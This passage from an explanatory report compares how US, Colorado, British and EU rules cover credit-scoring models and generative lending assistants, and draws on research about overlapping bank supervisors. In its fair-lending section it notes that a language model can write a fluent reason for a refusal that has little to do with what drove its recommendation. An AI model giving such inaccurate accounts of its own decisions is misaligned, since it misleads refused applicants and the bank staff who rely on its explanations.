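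A smaller change in wording may matter more to borrowers. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models, while SR 26-2 refers to "adverse financial consequences". A bank loses little money by wrongly refusing applicants from a poor district, so its validators could now reasonably rate the risk of a model that does this as low.

The agencies also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. They had already adopted a rule in 2021 that barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, so the change is smaller than it seems. But SR 11-7 had shaped examinations for a decade by then, and a bank that wants to spend less on validation can now cite the new statement.

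The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models at the same time. That document had an appendix on compliance as well as soundness. The new guidance is not specific to credit scoring and does not discuss discrimination.

### What a bank with a language-model agent must do

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine learning stays in scope. For everything outside its scope, the agencies write that a bank should use its own risk management and governance to determine the right controls.

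One loan can therefore pass through both kinds of system. Suppose an American bank uses an AI agent to read applicants' payslips and enter their income into a conventional credit score. An applicant earns $2,500 every two weeks, or about $5,400 a month, and pays $1,300 a month on her debts. The agent mistakes her fortnightly pay for monthly pay. On the invented two-factor scorecard from the earlier logistic regression example, with no listed postcode, this error raises her estimated default risk from 7.4% to 12.3%, so the bank, which has a 10% limit, refuses her. The bank may have validated the scorecard perfectly, but SR 26-2 does not describe how to validate the agent that supplied the wrong income.

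A prudent bank would test the agent on old files with known incomes, record what it reads and changes, limit what it can do without approval, and have staff check a sample of its work. No federal document on models obliges the bank to do these particular things. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in a trade newspaper, argues that the exclusion does not remove a bank's obligation to deal with the risks. That is correct, because three kinds of duty remain:

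- Supervisors can act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices, including those that stem from poor management of model risk. An agent that approves thousands of bad loans could qualify. One that wrongly refuses a few hundred people probably would not, because the bank stays sound.
- Fair lending law applies to the decision, whatever technology the bank uses to reach it.
- The bank remains responsible for work it gives to suppliers. Under the Bank Service Company Act, federal agencies can also examine the services a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself.

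In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that a bank may never see the code or training data behind a vendor's model, but they still expect it to understand the model's design and monitor its results. Generative tools fall outside this advice too, although they are the kind of product most banks buy.

### Fair lending law and its narrower enforcement

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. A lender that refuses an applicant must also give the specific main reasons, or say that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually considered. This is a problem for lenders that use a generative assistant, because a language model can produce a fluent reason for a refusal that has little to do with what caused its recommendation. A bank can reduce the problem by taking the reasons from its scoring model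 and using the assistant only to write the letter.

The Act's protection against hidden bias has weakened. A lending rule has a disparate impact if it treats everyone alike on paper but harms one group much more than others, as the postcode in the earlier example did. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and that July the OCC instructed its examiners to stop looking for them. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, proposed stating that the Act does not cover disparate impact. For home loans, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, still allows these claims.

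State authorities have filled some of the gaps. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its AI underwriting. She alleged that the lender had not tested its model for disparate impact, and that the model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state relied on its ordinary consumer protection and lending laws and did not need an AI law.

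### The promised questions about AI

In the April bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In June 2026, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. Meanwhile, regulators were questioning banks in writing and in conversation but had not yet prescribed anything.

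Five federal agencies issued the previous request in March 2021, asking how financial firms used AI, how they governed and controlled it, and what difficulties they had, according to RegReport's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI* (2021). The request created no duties. Five years later, the banking agencies rewrote their model guidance but left out the newest kind of AI, so banks have little reason to expect the next request to lead quickly to rules.

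Banks are unlikely to wait for guidance on generative AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's briefing from May, quotes an OCC report as saying that banks may consider expanding generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions". The report also names poor explainability, corrupted data and unsettled validation methods as problems. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers have to sort out these questions themselves. The agencies' caution is understandable, as guidance written for the language models of early 2026 would soon have been outdated. But they could have kept the general principles, such as independent testing, in force for generative systems and left only the methods open.

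### Colorado's second attempt at an AI law

The closest American counterpart to the AI Act was a state law that Colorado passed in 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, such as those on loans. It imposed duties on developers as well as on the companies that used their systems.

Colorado's AI Act had its own version of deemed compliance. A bank would have counted as compliant if a prudential regulator examined it under published rules on high-risk AI that were at least as strict as Colorado's and required regular audits for discrimination. SR 26-2, which has no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI, would probably not have qualified. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May 2026, before it had applied, so nobody had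 to settle the question.

The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls it narrower than its predecessor. According to *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026), lawmakers moved the focus from the technology to its outcomes. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) says banks must clearly disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a customer all the data the AI used to deny her a loan or an account, and give her a way to correct mistakes.

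The state's Department of Law has since adopted detailed rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a customer's request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Colorado's coverage of existing loans goes further than the EU's, where the Commission's draft guidelines leave out software that monitors existing borrowers. Lenders that use AI to make important decisions about existing loans in Colorado have to plan for the new duties.

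Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking and technology groups had asked the attorney general to revise the draft because it might conflict with existing laws and left little time to prepare. The attorney general's department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months. His concern about timing was reasonable, since the final rules arrived about a month before they apply.

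Crenshaw also wanted a narrower presumption about when a system "materially influences" a decision. This matters for an assistant that only drafts, because a bank could argue that its credit officer made the decision.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, which exempts personal data that financial firms collect under the federal financial privacy act. Most of the data in a loan file is exempt, so California's rules will often not cover lending decisions that Colorado's rules do.

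### Attempts to override state laws

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. One attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that criticised Colorado's 2024 act and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order works only through lawsuits and pressure, such as threats to withhold federal money.

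A bill in Congress could override state laws directly. It was stuck in committee in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026), but the article is weak evidence because it still gives the start date of the repealed act. In any case, Colorado went on to adopt its rules.

An older rule of federal banking law overrides state laws that would significantly interfere with a national bank's powers. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to assess such interference case by case. A duty to show an applicant her own data does not seem a heavy burden on lending, so a national bank would be unwise to rely on this rule to avoid that duty.

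### Three companies in Denver

Suppose a software firm sells the same generative assistant to two lenders in Denver, a national bank with $50 billion in assets and an online lender without a bank licence.

| | National bank | Online lender | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines it | OCC and CFPB | Colorado's Department of Law | Federal agencies can examine its services for the bank |
| SR 26-2 | Applies to the bank's scoring model but not to the assistant | Does not apply | Matters only if the bank asks for evidence |
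| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Applies | Applies | Normally does not apply, because the firm does not decide on loans |
| Colorado's AI law | Applies, unless a court finds that federal banking law overrides it | Applies | Lenders need the firm's records to meet their own duties |

The online lender has the simplest arrangement because the Department of Law both licenses it and enforces the AI law, so a single authority could see its loan files and its disclosures. But no bank supervisor asks whether anyone has validated its scoring model. If the model overrates borrowers, the lender and its investors lose money, and the borrowers end up with debts they can't repay.

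The bank has experienced validators and more frequent examinations, and it could argue in court that federal law protects it from the Colorado law. The software firm cannot make that argument because, since 2010, federal law has not extended a national bank's protection from state law to its agents or subsidiaries.

If the assistant misreads fortnightly pay, both lenders may refuse the same applicant, and neither has a duty to tell the other. The software firm is best placed to notice the pattern, but only if both lenders report the corrections that applicants ask for.

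### Britain relies on its existing regulators

British regulators have decided against AI-specific rules for finance. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), confirmed this in December 2025, explaining that the technology changes every three to six months, according to *UK Financial Services AI* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Glacis. Britain has no AI statute, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that produced material on AI in finance within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools.

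In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued supervisory statement SS1/23, the nearest British equivalent of SR 26-2. It sets out five principles: identify and classify models, govern them, develop and use them soundly, validate them independently, and limit the damage when they perform badly. One senior manager must take overall responsibility for this work.

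SS1/23 covers banks that have permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. A fast-growing online bank on the standard approach therefore falls outside it, even if it decides every loan by machine learning. The American agencies decide which banks to cover mainly by size.

For the banks it does cover, SS1/23 applies to more kinds of tools than SR 26-2 does. The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, while SR 26-2 requires a model to produce quantitative estimates. A generative assistant that writes "refuse, income too low" can therefore count as a model under the PRA's definition. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying its principles to important rule-based tools, which the American agencies exclude.

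In a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) described the principles in SS1/23 as technology-agnostic but written with AI in mind. She also reported that the PRA had met the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms in October 2025 to discuss how to apply the principles to machine learning, including explanation, independent validation and monitoring. SS1/23 is not itself a rule, but if a bank ignores its expectations, the PRA can act under its binding rules on governance and risk control.

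The FCA protects customers through two general regimes. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named managers answerable for their areas. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* suggests that the Duty could lead firms to tell customers about AI and make sure it does not discriminate. The Duty also requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes. A bank that does this properly would compare approval rates between groups, as a bank under the AI Act would, although the FCA does not require a bias test before launch.

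### The "wait and see" dispute

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance on consumer protection and managers' accountability by the end of 2026. It also called for AI-specific stress tests and quicker action on critical suppliers.

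The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The Treasury Committee published their replies on 16 April, the day before the American agencies issued SR 26-2. *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Regulation Tomorrow, reports the Treasury's reply that existing rules already oblige firms to manage AI risks.

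Breeden gave the most detailed answer, citing a survey of firms every two years, a consortium with industry, work with other countries to simulate how AI trading agents might all sell at once, and AI scenarios in cyber tests. The Bank's financial stability committee had found no sign that firms used generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

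Nearly everything on this list is a way of learning about AI. Of the measures Breeden cites, SS1/23 makes the most concrete demands on a bank's use of models, and it dates from 2023. The regulators can fairly say that they are not idle, but the Committee could fairly object that the letter gives banks few new instructions. Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable but offered scenario analysis within the Bank's broader programme instead of a separate exercise.

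The FCA has since moved part of the way by publishing examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples, published in October 2026 and updated on 1 December, come from its supervision and from firms that tested AI with its support. The planned topics were governance, model testing, fairness to customers and explainability, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026). Examples are quicker to revise than rules, which suits a technology that changes quickly, but a bank that departs from one has not necessarily broken a rule.

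The Mills Review, an FCA-commissioned study of AI in retail finance, made seven recommendations in the summer of 2026. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime will stay as they are, and that the FCA will review its perimeter, the boundary of the activities it regulates, within three to six months. Salem (2026), in the opinion article *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, sees the review as a departure from the hands-off approach to AI agents that make financial decisions. Whether it is one depends on where the FCA sets the perimeter. If a technology company outside the perimeter provides an agent that picks and applies for loans on a customer's behalf, strict duties on lenders will not help her when the agent picks badly.

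### One assistant under three systems

Suppose a large bank in each country uses a generative assistant that reads a consumer's loan file and drafts a decision for a credit officer to sign. The American bank is the one in Denver, and the British bank has approved internal models.

| | EU | United States (Denver) | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI law apply? | Yes, the high-risk duties from December 2027 | Colorado's law from January 2027, if the draft materially influences the decision | No |
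| Do rules or guidance on models cover it? | EBA loan guidelines; capital rules if its output feeds into capital | No | Probably, under SS1/23 |
| Must the bank test for bias before launch? | Yes | No | Not expressly, but it must monitor outcomes for groups |
| What can a refused applicant do? | Ask for an explanation | Get specific reasons; under Colorado's law, also see and correct the data | Complain to the bank, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service |

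The assistant counts as high-risk in the EU because it recommends a decision on an individual's credit. In the United States and Britain, its treatment depends more on how the bank classifies it. A British bank has to decide whether the assistant is a model and how thoroughly to validate it. An American bank has to design its own checks because SR 26-2 does not apply to the assistant.

Colorado's approach works best on errors like misread pay. The applicant sees "$2,500 a month" in the data, knows it is wrong, and can correct it. An EU bank might have caught the mistake in testing, but only if its test files included similar payslips.

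The postcode is harder for the applicant to challenge, because every fact in her file is correct and "area of residence" may look to her like an ordinary reason. The AI Act will require the EU bank to compare groups of applicants before launch, unless the grace period covers its system. The British bank should make the same comparison after launch under the Consumer Duty. The bank in Denver is under little federal pressure to compare groups at all, because its main supervisor has stopped examining for disparate impact.

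## Does having several supervisors make finance safer?

Many American banks have had two supervisors for decades. A bank with a state licence, or charter, answers to its state's banking department and also to either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, the deposit insurer. Economists have used examination records to measure what the second supervisor adds. It seems to add more when both examine a bank at the same time than when they take turns. Studies disagree about the effect of letting banks choose their supervisor.

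### Why a second supervisor might catch more

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (Landau, 1969), which scholars of government still cite, defends giving two agencies the same job. Critics have long seen this as waste. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) explains the case for overlap using the example of cars, which have both seat belts and airbags, and in many accidents neither would be enough on its own. Having both costs more money, but it is worth it if it prevents enough injuries.

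Suppose the credit models of a country's banks contain 100 serious faults, and one supervisor finds 60 of them. A second supervisor who is equally good and works independently finds 60% of the 40 that remain, which is 24. Together they find 84. In general, if one supervisor catches a share *p* of all faults and the other a share *q*, then:

share caught by at least one = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The table applies this to four invented arrangements.

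| Arrangement | Each supervisor catches | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
| One diligent supervisor | 60% | 60% |
| Two diligent supervisors who work independently | 60% | 84% |
| Two supervisors who each leave part of the work to the other | 30% | 51% |
| Two diligent supervisors who run the same test | 60% | 60% |

The formula holds only if the supervisors' mistakes are unrelated, so it doesn't apply to the last row. In an earlier example, a model greatly overestimated defaults in a poor district, but its predicted total exactly matched the actual number of defaults. Two or even three supervisors who compared only the totals would all approve that model.

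### Why it might catch less

Adding a second supervisor may make the first less diligent. Legislators usually see only whether a bank got into trouble. They can't easily tell which supervisor was careless, so each has less to lose by leaving the hard work to the other. If one diligent supervisor would catch 60% of problems, two supervisors working independently do worse than that once each catches fewer than about 37%.

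Supervisors can also leave it to each other to act after one has found a violation. Gersen (2013), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, describes rules on derivatives that either of two American agencies may enforce, the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Having two possible enforcers may not lead to more enforcement, because a case takes money and staff, so each agency might prefer that the other bring it, and then perhaps neither does. Marisam (2011), in *Duplicative Delegations*, found that American statutes often give two agencies the same power, mostly by accident or as a by-product of other aims. He argued that the most common result is that agencies abdicate the power.

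Agencies can also dispute which of them has authority. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes a federal lawsuit over this between the derivatives regulator and the energy regulator. While such a dispute lasts, a firm doesn't know whose instructions to follow.

Gersen classifies regulatory arrangements by whether agencies share authority and whether any part of the field is left uncovered. He calls shared authority "overlap" and the part that no agency clearly covers "underlap". A system can have plenty of both. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, note that critics have called American financial regulation both duplicative and woefully inadequate, since several agencies could supervise one bank while some non-bank firms had no supervisor. In the EU, two authorities will supervise a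 large German bank's credit model, while the AI assistant that summarises its loan files may have no supervisor.

Freeman and Rossi think that "redundancy" is a misleading word for most of this, because agencies with overlapping powers rarely do identical work. They distinguish four arrangements:

- Several agencies have essentially the same job, as when two American agencies enforce competition law.
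- Several agencies have the same purpose but cover different products, as in food safety, where one agency is responsible for meat and another for most other food.
- Agencies with different missions have to cooperate on some tasks, as park managers and border guards do on federal land along the border.
- Every agency must agree before something can happen, such as the building of a power line.

The supervision of the German bank's model fits the third description best. The ECB wants the bank to stay solvent, and BaFin, as market surveillance authority, will want the model to treat applicants properly. When the bank redesigns the model, the supervision comes closer to the fourth description, because either authority could stop the redesign.

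Overlap can still have benefits, and Freeman and Rossi list among them insurance against one agency's failure, better expertise and useful competition. An industry may also find it harder to win over two supervisors than one. Gersen describes a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which duplication brings the outcome closer to what the legislature wanted if the agencies' own preferences are far from the legislature's. If their preferences are close, the second agency mostly gives the first a chance to slacken.

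### Examiners who take turns

Theory allows either result, so the question needs evidence. Comparing banks that have different supervisors doesn't answer it, because cautious and reckless banks may prefer different supervisors. The American system accidentally provides a better test, because state and federal examiners have taken turns at many state-chartered banks since the mid-1990s, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition. They alternate every 12 months, or every 18 at smaller banks. Congress arranged this in the Riegle Act of 1994 to spare banks two examinations in one year.

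*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses the rotation to compare the two kinds of examiner at the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, known as CAMELS after its six parts: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The rating affects how much a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether regulators approve its mergers.

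Federal and state examiners use the same scale and rules but applied them differently. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of those to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. As a result, ratings repeatedly fell and rose. For every 100 banks, the first federal examination produced about seven more downgrades than upgrades, and state examiners reversed about five of these at the next visit. The difference was largest in the rating for management, which probably leaves examiners the most discretion.

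In the periods after a federal examination, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits. Their lending grew no more slowly, so stricter federal supervision doesn't seem to have restricted credit, at least in the short run. Some banks began to tidy up their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that overly soft state examiners were a bigger problem than overly harsh federal ones. States with a larger difference between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government money they received in the 2008 crisis. For individual banks, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between banks) in the difference between past federal and state ratings was associated with about a 40% higher likelihood of later receiving one of the two worst ratings.

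These links are weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings. The calendar determines which examiners a bank gets, but lenient supervisors are not spread randomly across states, so a state with a weak economy could have both lenient examiners and failing banks. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, and in the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* they write only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

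State examiners often upgraded banks that federal examiners had just downgraded. These reversals make it hard to defend the rotation as a way to save effort by alternating quick checks with thorough ones. State examiners were also most lenient, compared with their federal colleagues, when the local economy was doing badly, which is when banks most need a thorough check.

A state and a federal supervisor both used to oversee each state-chartered bank every year, until a reform had them alternate. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks, from two years before the change to two years after, with similar banks that had a single federal supervisor throughout. After the change, the rotating banks got better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. They also had lower costs, which was the purpose of the reform. Joint supervision had apparently been stricter than alternating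 supervision, presumably because a bank had to satisfy the tougher supervisor every year.

Local unemployment was the strongest explanation for the state examiners' leniency. When it was one standard deviation higher, the difference between state and federal examiners grew by about half. State supervisors seem to care about local jobs and credit, and a strict rating can leave a town without its bank. States that spent more on training examiners, or had more experienced ones, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank and the usual measures of corruption made no measurable difference. Examiners who later moved to jobs in finance were more common in the stricter states, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they had been soft on future employers.

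Washington Mutual is an example of the harm that inconsistent supervision can do. The savings bank, which had about $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008 while two federal agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC, oversaw it. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delayed action, which it attributed to inconsistency between the two agencies.

### Banks that choose their supervisor

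Supervising a bank jointly is different from competing to supervise it. American banks can choose their main federal supervisor by changing their charter, or by joining or leaving the Federal Reserve System. The OCC supervises banks with national charters.

In the 1970s the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, warned of a "competition for laxity", in which supervisors relax their standards to attract banks. Several supervisors have a motive to do this because banks pay them fees. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget when Chase Manhattan moved to a state charter in 1995, and that New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue when the successor bank moved back to a national charter in 2004.

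Rosen counted 2,298 cases of banks switching supervisor between 1977 and 2003. More than one bank in ten switched at least once. He excluded the third of switches that followed mergers, because a merger itself changes a bank's results, and compared the other banks' results before and after they switched. Banks that switched from 1992 onwards became more profitable. They held a little less capital for their size but failed no more often. He found that earlier switches had little effect on profit or risk. He concluded that the evidence did not fit a race to the bottom.

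Banks can have innocent reasons to switch supervisors. A bank may want to sell a product that its present supervisor doesn't allow, expand into other states or pay lower fees. In *Is Three a Crowd*, Rosen (2003) found that supervisors seem to specialise, so a bank that changes its strategy can do better under one that suits the new strategy. He also found signs that switching lets banks escape examiners who want a "quiet life" and discourage anything complicated. The law professor Arthur Wilmarth, quoted in a Richmond Fed article, says small banks moved to state charters after the financial crisis because state supervisors were closer and more willing to sit down with them.

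Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that banks got better ratings after they switched supervisors, whichever direction they switched in. He used differences in supervisors' fees to separate the effect of switching from the condition of the banks that switch. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched failed more often. This is what one would expect if supervisors give generous ratings to banks that switch to them.

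Rezende and Rosen can both be right. Suppose that 1,000 banks switch supervisors and 1,000 stay, and that each group has 900 sound banks, of which 1% fail, and 100 weak banks, of which 10% fail. Each group then has 19 failures, so switching looks harmless. Now suppose that supervisors rate every sound bank 2 and every weak bank 3, except that the switchers' new supervisors rate half of their weak banks 2. Among banks rated 2, the failure rate is 1% for those that stayed and about 1.5% for those that switched. The rate is higher for the switchers because their group includes 50 weak banks rated as sound, even though switching didn't make any bank weaker.

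Rosen's data also end in 2003, after a decade in which few banks failed, so his test had little chance of detecting extra risk. The 2008 crisis provided worse examples, such as Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, it moved because its earlier supervisors had become stricter about property valuations and critical of a risky type of mortgage.

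Supervisors and lawmakers then restricted banks' choice of supervisor. In July 2009 the council of American bank supervisors (FFIEC, 2009) stated that changes of charter must not undermine supervisory action. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis, limited switching by troubled banks, and the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) set out how the agencies would apply the limits. In *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, Camacho and Glicksman (2019) argue that more overlap might have been a better answer, and that Congress overlooked it. With more overlap, a bank would gain less from picking the weakest supervisor, because others would supervise it too.

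### Lending that moves out of reach

A firm can also leave its supervisor behind by moving the business to another country or another kind of company.

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied the money that banks in 26 countries sent to 120 others. Banks sent more to countries with fewer banking rules, and this effect was much stronger where the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. Lax rules alone did not attract much money, because banks also want to be repaid.

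In *Mortgage companies and regulatory arbitrage* (2016), Demyanyk and Loutskina studied American banking groups before the 2008 crisis. These groups could lend through a bank or through a mortgage company, which had lighter supervision. The mortgage companies lent to people with lower incomes and lower credit scores, and more of their borrowers defaulted. Because the same groups owned both kinds of lender, the difference in supervision is a plausible explanation. Demyanyk and Loutskina concluded that the existing rules could have limited the decline in lending standards if supervisors had applied them to every type of lender.

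Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, studied lenders outside banking groups. Non-banks' share of American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Over the same years, banks faced stricter capital rules, lawsuits over old mortgages and, in some cases, a tougher supervisor after the Office of Thrift Supervision closed. Banks withdrew most from the local markets where these burdens were heaviest, and non-banks partly replaced them. The researchers attributed about 60% of the non-banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology.

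The loans did not necessarily become worse. Online lenders served more creditworthy borrowers than other non-banks did. They charged about 0.15 percentage points more interest, or some $375 a year on a $250,000 mortgage, apparently because customers valued the convenience. The study does show that a rule for banks alone can shrink the part of the market it covers.

Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, used the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of its rules, to measure how many agencies oversee the same subject. Firms with more overlap among their regulators had higher costs, lower productivity and slower growth, and small firms were more likely to leave their industry. Inconsistency between agencies explained more of the harm than duplication did. The study covers firms in general and doesn't measure what the public gains in safety,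 so it can't show that adding a second supervisor does more harm than good.

### What carries over to the AI Act

These studies are about charters, ratings and loans, and none measures where financial firms place their AI work. They describe mechanisms, some of which the AI Act shares.

The supervisors differ most in their aims. State and federal examiners both check whether a bank is sound. The market surveillance authority checks whether the bank's AI harms people, which the prudential supervisor hardly looks for. Suppose that banks' credit models contain 100 faults that threaten solvency and 100 that cause unfair treatment of applicants, and that each authority finds 60% of the faults it looks for and, by chance, 10% of the others.

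| Arrangement | Solvency faults found | Unfair treatment found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prudential supervisor | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Two prudential supervisors | 84 | 19 | 103 |
| A prudential supervisor and an AI authority | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| The same, but the AI authority relies on the prudential supervisor and finds only 30% of unfair treatment | 64 | 37 | 101 |

With these invented figures, an AI authority that does its own work adds far more than a second prudential supervisor would. The last row shows the danger of deemed compliance. If the AI authority doesn't examine a bank because the bank is in good standing under financial law, most of that advantage disappears. Free riding is a more serious risk here than among American examiners, because the financial supervisor that the AI authority would rely on isn't looking for unfair treatment.

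An authority may rely on another supervisor because it sees too little itself, rather than out of laziness. In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) predicted American supervisors' ratings of banking groups from public data alone and got 70% to 80% right. The ratings were closer to the prediction when examiners had less access to private information, for instance because they worked further from the bank. An examiner who sees little beyond public information will therefore add little. This is a reason to worry about AI authorities, because the ECB sees a great deal of the largest banks but has no clear legal basis for passing on what it finds to those authorities.

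Charter shopping, by contrast, doesn't carry over well to AI supervision, because it needs two supervisors who offer roughly the same licence and benefit when a bank switches to them. A German bank can't move its credit model from BaFin to the Bundesnetzagentur, because the law determines which of them supervises it. Choosing a country is different, and Li (2019) warns against treating competition between jurisdictions as if it were competition between agencies. A software firm could settle in the member state with the most relaxed authority, but it would gain less than an American bank gains from a new charter, because authorities in every other country where it sells the system can still act against it. Moving out of the EU doesn't help either if a bank uses the system's output in the EU.

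The AI Act also closes the route that Demyanyk and Loutskina described, at least for credit scoring. A banking group that moves its car loans into a finance company without a bank licence may escape some capital rules, but the AI Act applies to the credit score whoever lends the money. The finance company could even have more to do than the bank if it doesn't qualify for deemed compliance. People who complain about duplication can easily overlook this advantage of a horizontal rule over a sectoral one. The American guidance on models, by contrast, has never applied to lenders without a bank licence.

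Duties under the AI Act depend on how a system is used, so lenders will be tempted to change what a system does. A lender might separate pricing from scoring, or describe a scoring tool as one that only prepares the file. The work on charters by Federal Reserve economists and academics doesn't directly measure how strong this temptation will be. But Buchak and colleagues found the biggest shifts where the burden on banks was heaviest, so the temptation should be strongest where compliance costs are highest relative to the loans, probably at small lenders.

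The problem that carries over best from bank supervision to the AI Act is that authorities apply the same text inconsistently. American examiners disagreed systematically, above all on the quality of management, even though they used the same rating scale and rules. The AI Act leaves authorities in 27 countries to decide what an "appropriate level of accuracy" means and how much bias a lender must remove. Until harmonised standards settle these points, one authority may well accept a bank's scoring model while another rejects the same model. The Washington Mutual case suggests that such disagreement is dangerous mainly when it delays action on a fault that somebody has already found.

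The causes of leniency may carry over too. State supervisors went easier on banks when local unemployment rose, and a national financial supervisor that enforces the AI Act as well as bank soundness could face a similar choice in a recession. For example, a small bank might protect itself by refusing almost everyone from a district where a factory has closed. The official responsible for the bank's survival may be relieved, while the official responsible for the AI Act ought to ask whether reliable borrowers are losing access to credit. For a small German bank, both officials work for BaFin. Biber (2012) describes whether to combine or split such decisions as a question that will always recur. Combining them makes it easier to share files, but also easier to neglect one aim in favour of the other without anyone noticing.

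Training and experience brought state examiners closer to the federal standard, while the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. An AI authority that wants effective checks would do well to hire a few people who can test a credit model for bias before hiring many to check that the paperwork is complete.

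## Which remedies have been proposed, and what would each one fix?

Most proposals would change the rules or the authorities that apply them, although hiring people who can test credit models for bias would help under any set of rules. Many proposals come from banks, which are more likely than loan applicants to notice duplicated requirements. A proposal that resolves a conflict can also create a gap, because the simplest way to stop two authorities from disagreeing about a model is to end one authority's oversight of it, and the other may not check for the same problems.

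### Switching off equivalent duties

Makers of some regulated products got this kind of relief in July 2026. The new Article 2(13) of the AI Act requires the Commission to identify where product law already gives the same protection. Suppose a lift maker uses a high-risk AI system to keep the doors from closing on passengers. If lift law required an equally protective risk analysis, the Commission could exempt the maker from the matching part of the AI Act.

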